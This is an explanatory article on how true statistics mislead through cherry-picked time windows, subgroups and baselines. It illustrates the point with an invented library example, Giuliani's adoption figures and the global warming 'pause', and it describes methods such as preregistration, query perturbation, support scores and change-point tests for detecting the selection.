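# Cherry-picked time windows, subgroups and baselines: how true numbers mislead and how the selection can be detected

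## How a chosen comparison misleads when every number is true

Cherry-picking means reporting one of several equally relevant results because it is favourable, without telling the audience that it was chosen for that reason. The reported result can still be correct, as when a government quotes unemployment from a favourable month or a drug company describes only the patients who improved. People can also cherry-pick without noticing, although the word suggests dishonesty, and this misleads their audience just as much. In research, other names for the practice include data dredging and p-hacking.

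An invented example shows how many comparisons a speaker can choose from. A town library started opening on Sundays in January 2014. The table gives its loans in thousands, along with the total for the library in the next town, which stayed closed on Sundays.

| Year | All loans | Children | Adults | Next town, all loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 2012 | 56 | 21 | 35 | 42 |
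| 2013 | 44 | 18 | 26 | 41 |
| 2014 | 47 | 21 | 26 | 39 |
| 2015 | 53 | 24 | 29 | 37 |
| 2016 | 50 | 24 | 26 | 36 |

Suppose someone asks in early 2017 how the library is doing. Loans have risen by 14% since 2013, fallen by 11% since 2012 and not changed since 2011. Of the fifteen possible comparisons between an earlier and a later year from 2011 to 2016, seven show a rise, seven show a fall and one shows no change.

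The start and end dates of a measured change are its *time window*. A *subgroup* is a part of the people or cases under study, and choosing one can produce a trend where the total shows none. For example, between 2011 and 2016, children's loans rose by 20% and adults' loans fell by 13%. The *baseline* is whatever the speaker compares the result with. So far that has been the library's own past, but it could also be the next town, where loans fell by 10% over the same five years. Against that baseline, the library's unchanged total looks like an achievement. One complete set of such choices is a *specification*, which in a statistical study also covers the variables, the controls, the model and the test. Even this toy table allows sixty specifications, because each of its fifteen windows can be used to compare all readers, children or adults with the library's own past, or to compare the library's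 total with the next town's.

A resident who reads that loans are up 14% since 2013 sees one of the sixty comparisons and has no way of knowing about the rest. In a real example from *Perturbation-based Detection and Resolution of Cherry-picking*, by Asudeh, Wu and colleagues, President Trump tweeted a comparison of his approval rating with President Obama's, using a single poll and the date that suited him best. Moving the dates slightly makes his advantage disappear.

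### Why the audience takes the comparison as typical

Checking charts for design tricks offers little protection against being misled. In *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023) studied Twitter posts that used charts to argue about the COVID-19 pandemic. Their research group, the Visualization Design Lab (2023), reports that only 11% of the misleading posts broke the usual rules of chart design, such as the rule against cutting off an axis. The others contained errors in reasoning, and cherry-picking was one of the common ones.

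The misleading part is something the speaker never states. "Loans are up 14% since 2013" leaves most listeners believing that lending is growing, and the philosopher Paul Grice had a name for such unstated content: *implicature*. On the account of Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, listeners can work it out because they assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being as informative as the conversation requires. A cooperative library director who knew that three of the other four start years gave a different answer would mention it, so listeners take her silence to mean that there is nothing to mention. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, use the word *paltering* for the deliberate creation of a false impression without a literal falsehood, and they count selective reporting among its forms. It can work about as well as lying. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues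 (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, had 80 students each negotiate the sale of an imaginary property with a buyer who secretly worked for the experimenters. The buyer planned a commercial development, which made the land worth far more. When the buyer admitted this, 92% of the sellers came away believing it; when the buyer lied, 3% did. When the buyer answered, truthfully, "We have only ever developed residential property before", 8% did. The sample was small, but a gap of that size does not need a large one. (Journals have retracted other papers by one of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, after questions about the data. Three of the other four report in Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* that she did not collect the data for this experiment.)

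The resident who hears about 2013 and asks nothing further is making a common mistake, one that people make even when nobody is trying to fool them. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke) found that a substantial share of experimental participants reasoned only from the information in front of them and treated the average of what they saw as the average of everything. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of this neglect of selection in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes.

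### Three routes to the same number

Paltering requires an intention to mislead, and a lot of cherry-picking has none. Three different people could have produced the library's 14%.

The director tries every start year and keeps 2013 because it gives the biggest rise. That is deliberate selection.

An analyst can let the data influence her choice of baseline without noticing. She plots the series, sees the low point in 2013, remembers that Sunday opening began the next January, and takes 2013 as the obvious place to start. She runs one comparison and would truthfully deny having tried others. But if 2013 had been an unusually good year, she would probably have called it unrepresentative and averaged the three years before Sunday opening, which is just as sensible. On these figures, that average is 50, the same as the average of the three years after, so that comparison shows no change.

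When the town council voted for Sunday opening in 2012, it wrote in the minutes that it would judge the scheme by comparing 2016 with the last year before the scheme started. This choice is legitimate because the council justified it before anyone knew the figures.

All three print the same sentence, with the same 44 and 50, so a reader can't tell them apart by inspecting the numbers. They differ in what each would have reported if the loan figures had been different. The council would have reported the change from 2013 to 2016 whatever it was.

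Disclosing a selection can also make it legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that a speaker can explicitly cancel an implicature, and "up 14% since 2013, the worst year of the six" roughly cancels the implicature that 2013 was an ordinary year. Choosing 2013 in advance would not make it ordinary, and some recovery is likely anyway after an unusually low figure (regression to the mean).

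Analysts have the most trouble recognising selection in their own work. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) write y for the data, φ for the analyst's choices and T for the resulting test statistic. A plan fixed in advance gives T(y; φ). A researcher who runs many tests and reports the best one computes T(y; φ_best(y)), which is what people usually mean by fishing. With forking paths, the researcher runs a single test, T(y; φ(y)), but chooses it in light of the data. Researchers told that they have a multiple-comparisons problem tend to answer that they did not fish, which may well be true even if they had no fixed plan.

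Two studies of the menstrual cycle, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, made different comparisons and both found statistically significant results. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. They counted days 6–14 as fertile and compared them with all other days. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, who studied voting, compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and left out the remaining days. The clothing study reported an effect for women in general, while the voting study reported a difference between single women and women in relationships. Beall and Tracy defended their fertile days as standard practice in the field, although the voting study used different ones. Gelman and Loken accept Beall and Tracy's word that they set out to test one hypothesis. But a pattern in pink alone, or only among the older women in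 the sample, would have fitted that hypothesis equally well and would have led to a different test.

### What selection does to a p-value

By convention, a result is called statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if there were no real effect and the researcher had fixed the analysis in advance. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students guessed the future position of erotic pictures correctly 53.1% of the time, where chance gives 50%, with p = 0.01. Taken at face value, this means that if nobody can see the future, an experiment like Bem's will produce a score at least that extreme about one time in a hundred.

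That reading holds only if the analysis was fixed in advance. Bem's students also guessed the positions of non-erotic pictures, and did no better than chance. Gelman and Loken point out that success on all the pictures together, on the non-erotic ones alone, in one half of the session, or among one sex would also have counted as a finding. The one-in-a-hundred chance applies to a single comparison. The chance that at least one such comparison would succeed is larger, and nobody can calculate it without knowing what Bem would have done with other data. Bem replied that the hypothesis about erotic pictures came from earlier research. Gelman and Loken do not dispute this, but they observe that a score significantly below chance would also have fitted the hypothesis, because it could have been explained as arousal interfering with precognition. Independent attempts to replicate the experiments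 failed.

In the simplest case the size of the problem is easy to work out. When there is no effect, a test with its threshold at 0.05 stays negative 95% of the time. If k tests are independent, all of them stay negative with probability 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k.

If a researcher tests a useless drug on separate subgroups, the chance of getting at least one result with p < 0.05 is 23% with five subgroups, slightly more than half with fourteen, and about 64% with twenty.

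Real analyses are seldom independent, because they reuse the same data. This usually lowers the chance of at least one false positive. If each pair among twenty ordinary two-sided tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 42%; if the tests are perfect copies of one another, it is 5%, as for a single test. The expected number of false positives is still 20 × 0.05 = 1, so they turn up less often but in clusters, and five significant results from overlapping subgroups may all come from one chance fluctuation. Dependence can also raise the chance of at least one false positive. A one-sided test for a rise and another for a fall, each with a 5% false positive rate, cannot both succeed on the same figures, so their chances add up to 10%, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests.

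The formula describes fishing, where someone runs all k tests. With forking paths, k appears to be 1. Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, describes the usual exchange, in which a researcher notices a pattern among men but not women, tests that one pattern, and tells critics that there was only one comparison. Gelman also counts the comparisons that the researcher would have made had the data been different. The American Statistical Association takes much the same position in its official statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduce in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. The association holds that choosing what to present based on the results severely compromises their interpretation unless the researcher discloses the choice and the reason for it.

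### Fixing the choice in advance, or asking about the alternatives

The direct remedy is *preregistration*, a public record of the analysis plan that researchers make before they see the results. It fixes the analytic choices φ in advance, so they no longer depend on the data y. Gelman and Loken recount how Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and significant link between political attitudes and performance on a perceptual task. They then repeated the study instead of publishing it, using a large new sample and making every analytic decision in advance. If the first estimate was right, the repeat had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = 0.59.

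This suits fields where new data are easy to collect. Researchers can't rerun a financial crisis, and if they have known an election's results for years, a plan for analysing them is not really made in advance. For such work, Gelman and Loken recommend analysing all the relevant comparisons instead of one. The specification curve, which plots the results from many defensible specifications, is based on the same idea.

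A reader who sees only the finished statement usually has no plan to check it against, but can still ask what else the speaker could reasonably have reported and whether it would have supported the same conclusion. Asudeh and colleagues measure this with a support score, the share of reasonable alternatives that agree with the statement.

People will mostly disagree about which comparisons are reasonable. If the claim is that loans rose after Sunday opening, comparing 2011 with 2012 is irrelevant, because both years came before the change. A relevant window starts in 2011, 2012 or 2013 and ends in 2014, 2015 or 2016. Of those nine windows, four show a rise, four show a fall and one shows no change, so the claim has little support. However, the library did better than the next town's in seven of the nine, so a resident could fairly reject the claim that lending is growing and still suspect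 that Sunday opening helped.

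## New York adoptions under Giuliani: choosing the two periods to compare

Rudy Giuliani was mayor of New York City from January 1994 to December 2001. In May 2007, in the first Republican debate of the 2008 presidential campaign, he said that he had encouraged adoptions as mayor and that "adoptions went up 65 to 70 percent". FactCheck.org obtained the city's figures. Jackson, Novak and colleagues (2007), in *Republican Candidates Debate*, found that adoptions rose by 73% between 1994 and 1997 and then fell by 32% before he left office, a net rise of 17%.

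The campaign stood by its number. Jackson (2007), in *Levitating Numbers*, reports the reason it gave. In 1996 Giuliani had created the Administration for Children's Services, an agency to protect children and encourage adoption, and the campaign compared the six years from that point with the six years before. Its arithmetic was right: there were 66.5% more adoptions in 1996–2001 than in 1990–1995. (Jackson gives the later period as 1996–2002, which would be seven years.)

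*On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) gives approximate yearly figures from 1996 on. Published percentages give rough estimates for the two years before that. The 73% rise from 1994 to 1997 implies about 2,300 adoptions in 1994, and a comparison of Giuliani's two terms, described below, implies about 3,600 in 1995. The 1995 estimate fits a report by the New York news outlet City Limits that the yearly number stayed between 3,600 and 4,000 in the five years before 2000. These are fiscal years, so 1995 means the twelve months from July 1994.

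| 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 3,800 | 3,750 | 3,100 | 2,700 | 2,650 |

Adoptions from 1996 to 2001 totaled 20,950. If that is 66.5% more than in the previous six years, those years had about 12,600 adoptions, of which 5,900 were in 1994 and 1995. That leaves an average of about 1,700 a year for 1990–1993, before Giuliani became mayor. So most of his 65 to 70 percent increase comes from comparing the late 1990s with the low numbers of the early 1990s. Comparing two six-year totals also doesn't show that adoptions had already more than doubled by 1995, before the agency existed, or that they fell every year after 1997.

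Comparing Giuliani's first term with his second instead shows a 1% fall in adoptions, from 13,500 in 1994–1997 to 13,350 in 1998–2001.

Campaign aides defended the long periods to Tobin (2007), in *That's one way to slice the numbers. There are others*. They said that six-year blocks smooth out the peaks and valleys of single years, that the early spike came from a backlog of foster children waiting for families, and that even in Giuliani's last two years the numbers were higher than under his predecessor, David Dinkins. These points are reasonable. But by September 2007 the campaign was citing a larger rise, 133%, from comparing all eight of Giuliani's fiscal years with the eight before them. *Creative math by an abortion-rights mayor* (Adair and Tobin, 2007) reports that he claimed 135% in December. The new comparison splits the series at his first budget, so the founding of the agency,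 the original reason for using six years, no longer explains the choice of periods. If the campaign had chosen its periods because of the agency, it would have had no reason to change them. On the other hand, the larger number was already available in May, and Giuliani did not use it then. Tobin, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, rated the claim half-true.

### Turning the claim into a query

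A fact-checker who knows that mayors serve four-year terms might think to compare Giuliani's two terms. Wu, Agarwal and colleagues tried to automate the search for such comparisons in *Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (2014), and the same group developed the method further in 2017. They treat a claim as a database query with adjustable parameters and "perturb" the query by changing those parameters to see how the answer changes.

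Giuliani's claim needs three parameters. The length of each period is w, the last year of the later period is t, and d is the number of years between the end of the earlier period and the end of the later one. If x_i is the number of adoptions in year i, the query is

q(w, t, d) = (x_{t−w+1} + … + x_t) / (x_{t−d−w+1} + … + x_{t−d}).

The debate claim uses the parameter values (6, 2001, 6), which give a result of 1.665. Every other setting of the three parameters also gives a result, and together the results form a surface on which the claim is one point. The claim would be suspicious if that point were an isolated peak, with much lower results at nearby settings.

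The second ingredient is a strength function, which compares a new result r with the claimed result r₀:

strength = r/r₀ − 1.

The strength score is zero for the original claim, negative for weaker claims and positive for stronger ones. For a claim that something fell, the fraction used to calculate the score is inverted. In *Computational Fact Checking through Query Perturbations*, Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2017) kept the length of the periods at six years and varied the other two parameters. Most settings weakened Giuliani's claim, though some strengthened it.

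Many of those settings, such as two thirteen-year periods or periods in the 1970s, make no sense for judging a mayor. The third ingredient is therefore a sensibility function, which multiplies a score for naturalness by a score for relevance. For naturalness, an ordinary number of years scores 1, a multiple of four scores e (about 2.7) and a multiple of eight scores e² (about 7.4), because New York's mayors serve four-year terms. The function multiplies the naturalness scores of the length w and the distance d. Relevance falls off along a bell curve as each parameter moves away from its value in the original claim, with standard deviations of 5 years for the length, 10 for the distance and only 1 for the end year, since the end of Giuliani's time in office is fixed.

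The two-term comparison is (4, 2001, 4). Its naturalness is e × e, or 7.4. Its length and distance each differ from the original's by two years, so its relevance is exp(−2²/50 − 2²/200) = exp(−0.1), or 0.90 of the original's. Multiplying the two gives a score of 6.7. The original comparison scores 1 because six is not a multiple of four. The table applies the same formulas to the other comparisons people made in 2007.

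| Comparison | (w, t, d) | Result | Strength | Sensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate claim | (6, 2001, 6) | 1.665 | 0 | 1 |
| Start and end of tenure | (1, 2001, 7) | 1.17 | −0.30 | 0.6 |
| First and second term | (4, 2001, 4) | 0.99 | −0.41 | 6.7 |
| Campaign's later version | (8, 2002, 8) | 2.33 | +0.40 | 30 |

A good counterargument should be sensible and should also weaken the claim a lot. These aims conflict because a checker who accepts stranger comparisons can usually find a more damaging one. The program keeps a comparison only if no other is better on one criterion without being worse on the other, and it lists the most sensible first. Its top answer for Giuliani was (4, 2001, 4). In 2014 the group had used FactCheck.org's 17% as the counterargument. They dropped it in the later paper because a comparison of two single years depends too much on chance fluctuation, which was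 also the campaign's complaint.

The search can also start from the percentage and look for the periods. Giuliani never told the debate audience which years he meant, so Wu and colleagues gave the program only his "65 to 70 percent" and the dates of his time in office, and had it search for sensible comparisons that would produce such a number. Its first result compared 1998–2001 with 1991–1994, and its second compared 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, the periods the campaign had used. This may be the more useful of the two searches for a listener who hears a percentage without dates.

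Wu and colleagues also propose summary measures for the whole surface. *Fairness* is the average strength of the alternatives, weighted by sensibility, so a negative value means that the claim overstates. *Robustness* counts only the alternatives that weaken the claim:

robustness = exp(−Σ sensibility × min(0, strength)²),

where the sensibilities add up to 1. Suppose a checker considers just the two-term comparison and the campaign's eight-year version, and gives them equal weight. Their strengths, −0.41 and +0.40, almost cancel, so the claim looks fair. Its robustness is 0.92, where 1 would mean that no alternative weakens it. Over the full set of alternatives, too, Giuliani's claim does better on fairness than on robustness.

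### The share of alternatives that agree

The support score of Asudeh and colleagues is simpler, because it gives every reasonable comparison the same weight. To compute it, they start from two sets of points, R(b) for the allowed beginnings and R(e) for the allowed ends, which together make up the *support region*. A statement is a range into which the change should fall. For "adoptions went up" that is anything above zero. With y for the yearly number,

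support = (valid pairs b, e with y(e) − y(b) in the claimed range) / (all valid pairs b, e).

Where time or place varies continuously, areas or volumes replace the counts.

Sometimes the claim itself determines which beginnings and ends can be compared. One example is the absurd claim that northern summers are colder than winters. Someone could support it by citing Ann Arbor, Michigan, where it was 58°F on 18 August 2012 and 66°F on 15 March. The beginning can be any summer day and the end any winter day, but a validity constraint removes meaningless pairs, such as a summer day in one city and a winter day in another. Shifting the two chosen dates by a few days makes the claim fail.

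Someone has to choose which years to compare for Giuliani. If the start can be 1994 (when he took office), 1995 (his first budget) or 1996 (the new agency), and the end can be 2000, 2001 or 2002, there are nine possible pairs. The three that start in 1994 show a rise and the other six show a fall, so the claim "adoptions went up" has a support of 3/9. None shows a rise near 65%; the largest, from 1994 to 2000, is about 35%. If only spans of six years or more count as valid, three of the falling pairs drop out and the support becomes 3/6.

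The method handles longer periods the same way, treating each as a single point with a starting year and a length, so 1996–2001 becomes the point (1996, 6) with the value 20,950. Nine pairs are easy to count by hand, but daily readings from thousands of places produce billions of pairs. Much of the paper by Asudeh and colleagues consists of algorithms that avoid checking them one at a time, either by sorting the values first or by estimating the score from a random sample.

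A speaker can also choose the level of detail. In the same 2007 debate, Congressman Duncan Hunter credited a border fence near San Diego with cutting the smuggling of people and drugs by more than 90%. Jackson and colleagues found that arrests of border crossers had fallen by 76% in the San Diego sector but had risen farther east, by 591% in the Tucson sector between 1992 and 2004. Conversely, a total can hide groups that moved in different directions, as in the library example. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* (Lin, Youngmann and colleagues, 2021) addresses this second problem with a method that breaks the groups in a statement into smaller ones, scores how well the statement holds there, and identifies the large subgroups that contradict it.

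### Who decides which alternatives are sensible

The nine pairs above gave a support of one third. If the starting years are 1992, 1993 and 1994 instead, the support rises to nine out of nine, because there were fewer adoptions in each of those years than in any of the three end years. Both regions are defensible, because the first suits a claim about what happened during Giuliani's time in office, and the second suits a claim that the city arranged more adoptions by the end of it than before he arrived. His sentence could mean either, although "went up when I was mayor" sounds much more like the first.

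Wu and colleagues' weights have the same problem. Under their formula, the campaign's later comparison is the most sensible in the table, at 30, because eight years is two full terms, but it is also the most flattering. Their program could not have considered it, since it needs years before 1989, when their data start. A search for counterarguments would have left it out anyway, because it strengthens the claim. With a longer series, though, it would have shifted the fairness score in Giuliani's favour, with more than four times the weight of the two-term comparison.

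Even the fact-checkers' numbers depend on which years they chose. Jackson and the campaign agreed that the Giuliani years were fiscal 1995 to 2002, starting with the first city budget for which he was responsible. Wu and colleagues use 1994 to 2001, which gives a fall of 1% between the first four years and the last four. On the agreed years, the totals are 15,000 and 12,200, a fall of 19%. FactCheck.org's rise of 17% starts from fiscal 1994, which began under Dinkins. Adoptions fell by 26% from 1995 to 2002, and a checker who disliked Giuliani could have quoted that figure with a good reason for the dates.

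Both papers leave this choice to people who know the subject. Wu and colleagues point out that the adoption data alone could never show that mayoral terms are a natural unit. Asudeh and colleagues leave the support region to a domain expert wherever the statement does not settle it, and think that such an expert would not find the questions difficult. That is true for summer and winter, but it seems too optimistic for a politician's record, since the people who know most about New York's adoption figures in the 1990s include the mayor's staff. The method does make the choice visible. An opponent can change a published region or set of weights and run the analysis again, whereas Giuliani's listeners did not know which years he was comparing.

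A second test by Wu and colleagues shows how much the results depend on these definitions. A 2010 television advertisement for Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman from Georgia, said he had voted with Republican leaders 65% of the time. That was his rate of agreement with John Boehner in 2010 alone. When the program moved the start of the period back to 2009, 2008 and 2007, the rate dropped to 60%, 57% and 54%. The program also searched for well-known liberal Democrats with surprisingly high rates, and found Dennis Kucinich at 42% and Jackie Speier at 47%. FactCheck.org had made the same point with Jim Clyburn, who agreed with Boehner 44% of the time even though his job as Democratic Whip was to keep his party in line. The program missed Clyburn because it measured how recognisable politicians were by the length of their Wikipedia pages and ignored the offices they held.

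A fact-checker can also cherry-pick before comparing any periods, by choosing which numbers to verify. Sintos, Agarwal and Yang (2019), in *Selecting Data to Clean for Fact Checking*, study a checker who suspects errors in the data but can verify only some of it. In their example, a town recorded 9,010 crimes in 2014, 9,275 in 2015, 9,300 in 2016, 9,125 in 2017 and 9,430 in 2018. A critic of the current administration complains that crimes went up by more than 300 in the last year. A checker who only wants to refute this should verify the 2015 figure. If the true number is slightly higher, say 9,315, crimes rose just as much from 2014 to 2015, under the previous administration. Verifying the 2016 figure is unlikely to help as much. A checker who wants to know whether the increase was unusual would instead verify whichever years most reduce the uncertainty about that. Sintos and colleagues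 prove that the two aims can lead to different choices, though under some assumptions they lead to the same ones.

None of these methods test whether the number of adoptions is the right thing to measure. When it dropped to 3,145 in fiscal 2000, a spokesperson for the children's agency told City Limits that this was the predictable result of a sharp dip in the number of children entering foster care some years earlier. If so, there were fewer children to adopt, and the fall after 1997 is poor evidence that the agency was doing badly. The earlier rise is also poor evidence that it was doing well, because it began long before 1996. Adoptions per child in foster care would be a fairer measure of what the city was doing, but changing w, t and d can't produce it, because the query always divides one number of adoptions by another.

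## Global warming since 1998: choosing a hot year as the start

People who claimed that global warming stopped in 1998 had to choose only a start date, because their period ran up to the present. A very strong El Niño had made 1998 the hottest year on record at the time. During an El Niño, the trade winds over the tropical Pacific weaken, warm water spreads eastward, and the ocean releases heat that raises the average global temperature for about a year. El Niño's cool counterpart, La Niña, followed in 1999 and 2000. Some cooling was likely after such an extreme year, whatever the long-term trend (regression to the mean).

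*The “Pause” in Global Warming* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2016) reports that the Australian geologist Bob Carter was saying by 2006 that warming had stopped in 1998. In a debate in Canada in 2009, Lord Lawson, a former British finance minister, said, "There has been no further warming this century." The journalist George Monbiot, who was also in the debate, accused him of cherry-picking 1998. A defence of Lawson on the website of Net Zero Watch, a British group that campaigns against climate policy, rejects the charge and says that someone who looks for the flat parts of a temperature series is simply "reading the graph as any impartial scientist would do."

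Monbiot's criticism was not entirely fair, because Lawson's period began in 2001, not 1998. Monbiot also objected that eight of the ten warmest years on record had come since 2001, but that would also be true if temperatures had risen earlier and then levelled off. Lawson relied on HadCRUT3, a British temperature series. The defence cites a Met Office analysis of that series, which found a rise of 0.07 ± 0.07 °C from 1999 to 2008, and no rise after correcting for El Niño and La Niña.

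For a few years, the claim about 1998 was also literally defensible. *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context* (Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues, 2018) points out that an analyst who used HadCRUT3 in early 2012 would have found a slightly negative trend since 1998. Later that year HadCRUT4 replaced HadCRUT3, and the same calculation gave a positive trend. HadCRUT3 had data for only 82% of the Earth's surface and missed much of the Arctic, which was warming two to three times as fast as the rest of the world.

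### What other dates give

The *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) from the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, shows how much a temperature trend depends on its start and end dates. Each trend is the slope of a straight line fitted to the temperatures, in °C per decade.

| Period | Trend | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–2009 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| 1996–2010 | 0.14 | 0.03 to 0.24 |
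| 1997–2011 | 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| 1998–2012 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 1951–2012 | 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.14 |

Moving the 15-year window back two years, from 1998–2012 to 1996–2010, nearly triples the warming trend. The uncertainty range for 1998–2012 includes both zero and the long-term rate of 0.12°C per decade, so those 15 years can't show whether warming had stopped or was continuing at that rate. The IPCC warned that short trends are "very sensitive to the beginning and end dates" and noted that this one starts with a strong El Niño.

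The end date also matters. In NASA's current annual averages, the trend is about 0.13 ± 0.11 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012 and 0.25 ± 0.05 from 1998 to 2025 (simple 95% margins). The other start years from 1995 to 2000 give trends of 0.13 to 0.17 when the period ends in 2012 and 0.25 to 0.27 when it ends in 2025. The start year now makes little difference, because the series is longer and because NASA has revised its data and includes estimates for the Arctic.

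Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes calculated every 15-year trend between 1970 and 2014 in four datasets. All 31 windows showed warming in every dataset, so the claim that temperatures had not risen over fifteen years would have a support score of zero. But the rate varied a lot. In one dataset it was 0.31 °C per decade for the fifteen years centred on 1999 and 0.11 °C per decade for those centred on 2005. In three of the four datasets, the unusually fast warming of 1992–2006 was further from the average rate than the slow period that followed, but it attracted far less research.

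Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2018), in *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context*, found 224 papers that mentioned a pause or hiatus in warming in the title or abstract. Ninety of them gave both the dates and the dataset. Their start years ranged from 1995 to 2004 and their durations from about 10 to 20 years, usually with little or no statistical justification. Many of these papers assumed the pause existed and looked for its causes, so they are not ninety separate findings that it did.

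### Testing a period that someone picked because it was slow

Some arguments for a slowdown don't start in 1998. In 2016 the climate scientist John Fyfe and colleagues compared 2001–2014 with 1972–2000 and said that warming was significantly slower in the later period. Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill tested this claim in *Global temperature evolution* (2017). The warming rate fell from 0.17 °C per decade to 0.03 in the HadCRUT4 series and from 0.17 to 0.07 in NASA's.

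In an ordinary significance test, the HadCRUT4 result looks like good evidence of a slowdown. If the underlying trend had not changed, a randomly chosen 14-year period would show warming this slow less than 2% of the time in HadCRUT4 and less than 10% of the time in NASA's series.

But researchers singled out 2001–2014 because warming had been slow in those years. Rahmstorf and colleagues compare this to throwing two dice. A double one on the first throw, which has a probability of 1 in 36, is some reason to suspect that the dice are loaded. Someone who keeps throwing until a double one comes up has learned nothing about the dice, since even fair dice will more likely than not produce one within 25 throws.

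There are thirty 14-year periods between 1972 and 2014, many of them overlapping. A fair test has to ask how slow the slowest of the thirty would be if the trend had never changed. Rahmstorf and colleagues answered this with a simulation:

1. They measured the warming rate and the year-to-year scatter in 1972–2000.
2. They generated 10,000 artificial records of 43 years, all with that constant warming rate plus random variation of the same size. None of these records contained a real slowdown.
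3. They searched each record for any 14-year period that warmed as slowly as 2001–2014, or more slowly.

At least one stretch of warming that slow appeared in 31% of the simulated records based on HadCRUT4 and in 73% of those based on NASA's data. For the thirteen years 2000–2012, another popular choice, the figures were 65% and 96%. With NASA's data, a stretch that slow was therefore to be expected. These percentages are probably too low, because the simulation treated the length of the period as fixed, when researchers had also chosen the length after seeing the data.

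Critics of the pause literature could also have been selective, by using revised data that earlier researchers did not have. Risbey and colleagues addressed this by collecting old versions of the datasets and repeating the tests on the data available each year. They also tested many combinations of start and end dates. Only the old HadCRUT data gave any sign of an unusual slowdown. For a few isolated periods of 13, 14 or 16 years, just 4% to 5% of the simulated records contained a slower stretch. With the later HadCRUT data, the figure never fell below 8%. One would also expect a few low values from testing so many periods.

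### A jump between two lines can hide warming

Many papers fitted one straight line to the years before the supposed pause and another to the years after it began, without requiring the second line to start where the first ended. Suppose the first line ends at 0.30 °C above some reference level and the second stays flat at 0.45 °C. Neither slope includes the 0.15 °C jump between the lines, which equals about nine years of warming at 0.17 °C per decade. Temperatures in this example jumped and then stayed level, so saying that "warming stopped" leaves out the jump.

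When Risbey and colleagues fitted separate trend lines before and after 1998, the HadCRUT3 trends since 1998 were close to zero for end years from 2008 to 2012. When they required the lines to meet in 1998, the trend was at least 0.1 °C per decade in every dataset and for every end year, even with the data available at the time.

Using separate lines also affects the significance test, because a jump in height can improve the fit as well as a change in slope. The Chow test allows for both. When Rahmstorf and colleagues applied it to a break in 2001, it gave p = 0.0635 for HadCRUT4 and p = 0.295 for the series from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Neither result is significant, even before correcting for choosing the year after seeing the data. When they required the lines to meet, none of the five datasets reached even 80% confidence that the trend had changed in 2001.

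Surface temperature can jump when the ocean releases heat, so an analyst might have a good physical reason to include a break. But Rahmstorf and colleagues think a break in the long-term trend is probably unphysical, and Risbey and colleagues found that the papers claiming a pause seldom justified including a break.

### Change-point tests

A *change-point test* looks for the date of a change instead of taking one from the analyst. The simplest version fits a line with one bend:

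x(t) = α + βt before t_c

x(t) = α + βt + Δβ(t − t_c) after t_c

Here x is the temperature, β is the original warming rate, t_c is the date of the bend and Δβ is the change in the rate. The program tries every possible date and keeps the one that fits best. This is also a search for the most favourable result, so the test has to allow for it. The analyst runs the same search on simulated records with no bend and checks how often it finds a bend as convincing as the one in the real data.

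The simulations also need realistic noise. A warm year is more likely after another warm year, so random variation can produce runs of warm or cool years that look like a change of trend. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024) show in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* that a test that ignores this dependence between years finds several changes after 1970 in the HadCRUT data, including a false acceleration in 2012.

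Rahmstorf and colleagues ran a change-point analysis on five temperature datasets up to 2016. They found changes in the trend in the 1910s, in the early 1940s and around 1970, but none since 1980. Warming has been fairly steady since about 1970, after nearly three decades with no rise.

However, these tests are not very sensitive to recent changes. Beaulieu and colleagues calculate that the warming rate would have had to increase by 84% in 2010 for the change to be detectable in 2024. A change of about 35% would become detectable only around 2035. The same limits apply to slowdowns, so warming could have slowed by half for fifteen years without the test detecting it. The results are strong evidence against the claim that the data had established a slowdown, but they can't rule out a modest one.

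### The case for a real slowdown

Some of the disagreement is about what "pause" means. *Hiatus or Bye-atus?* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes, 2015) separates four questions: whether warming stopped, whether it slowed, whether it fell behind the predictions of climate models, and what caused the variation. Evidence of a slowdown does not show that warming stopped. The IPCC's 2013 report blurred this distinction by calling the lower warming trend of 1998–2012 a "hiatus". The German government objected to the word because warming had slowed but not paused.

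The same researchers also tested the stronger claim, that warming had stopped, by showing 25 economists a graph of global temperatures up to 2010, labelled as world agricultural output, with a statement that growth had "stopped in 1998". The economists generally found the statement misleading and said the data contradicted it, but they were divided on whether it might be compatible with the data in a narrow sense. Because the sample was small and the question was about growth stopping, the experiment provides little evidence about whether warming slowed.

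Fyfe and colleagues argued that surface warming was slower in the early 2000s than in the preceding decades and that this deserved an explanation. They did not claim that warming had stopped. According to Risbey and colleagues, Fyfe and colleagues also objected to baselines that start before 1972. This is a good objection because the IPCC's comparison period of 1951–2012 includes about twenty years with no warming trend, which lowers the long-term average to 0.12 °C per decade and makes the later slowdown look smaller. Rahmstorf and colleagues accepted the 1972 baseline when they tested the claim of a slowdown, but they disagreed that the difference in warming rates was significant.

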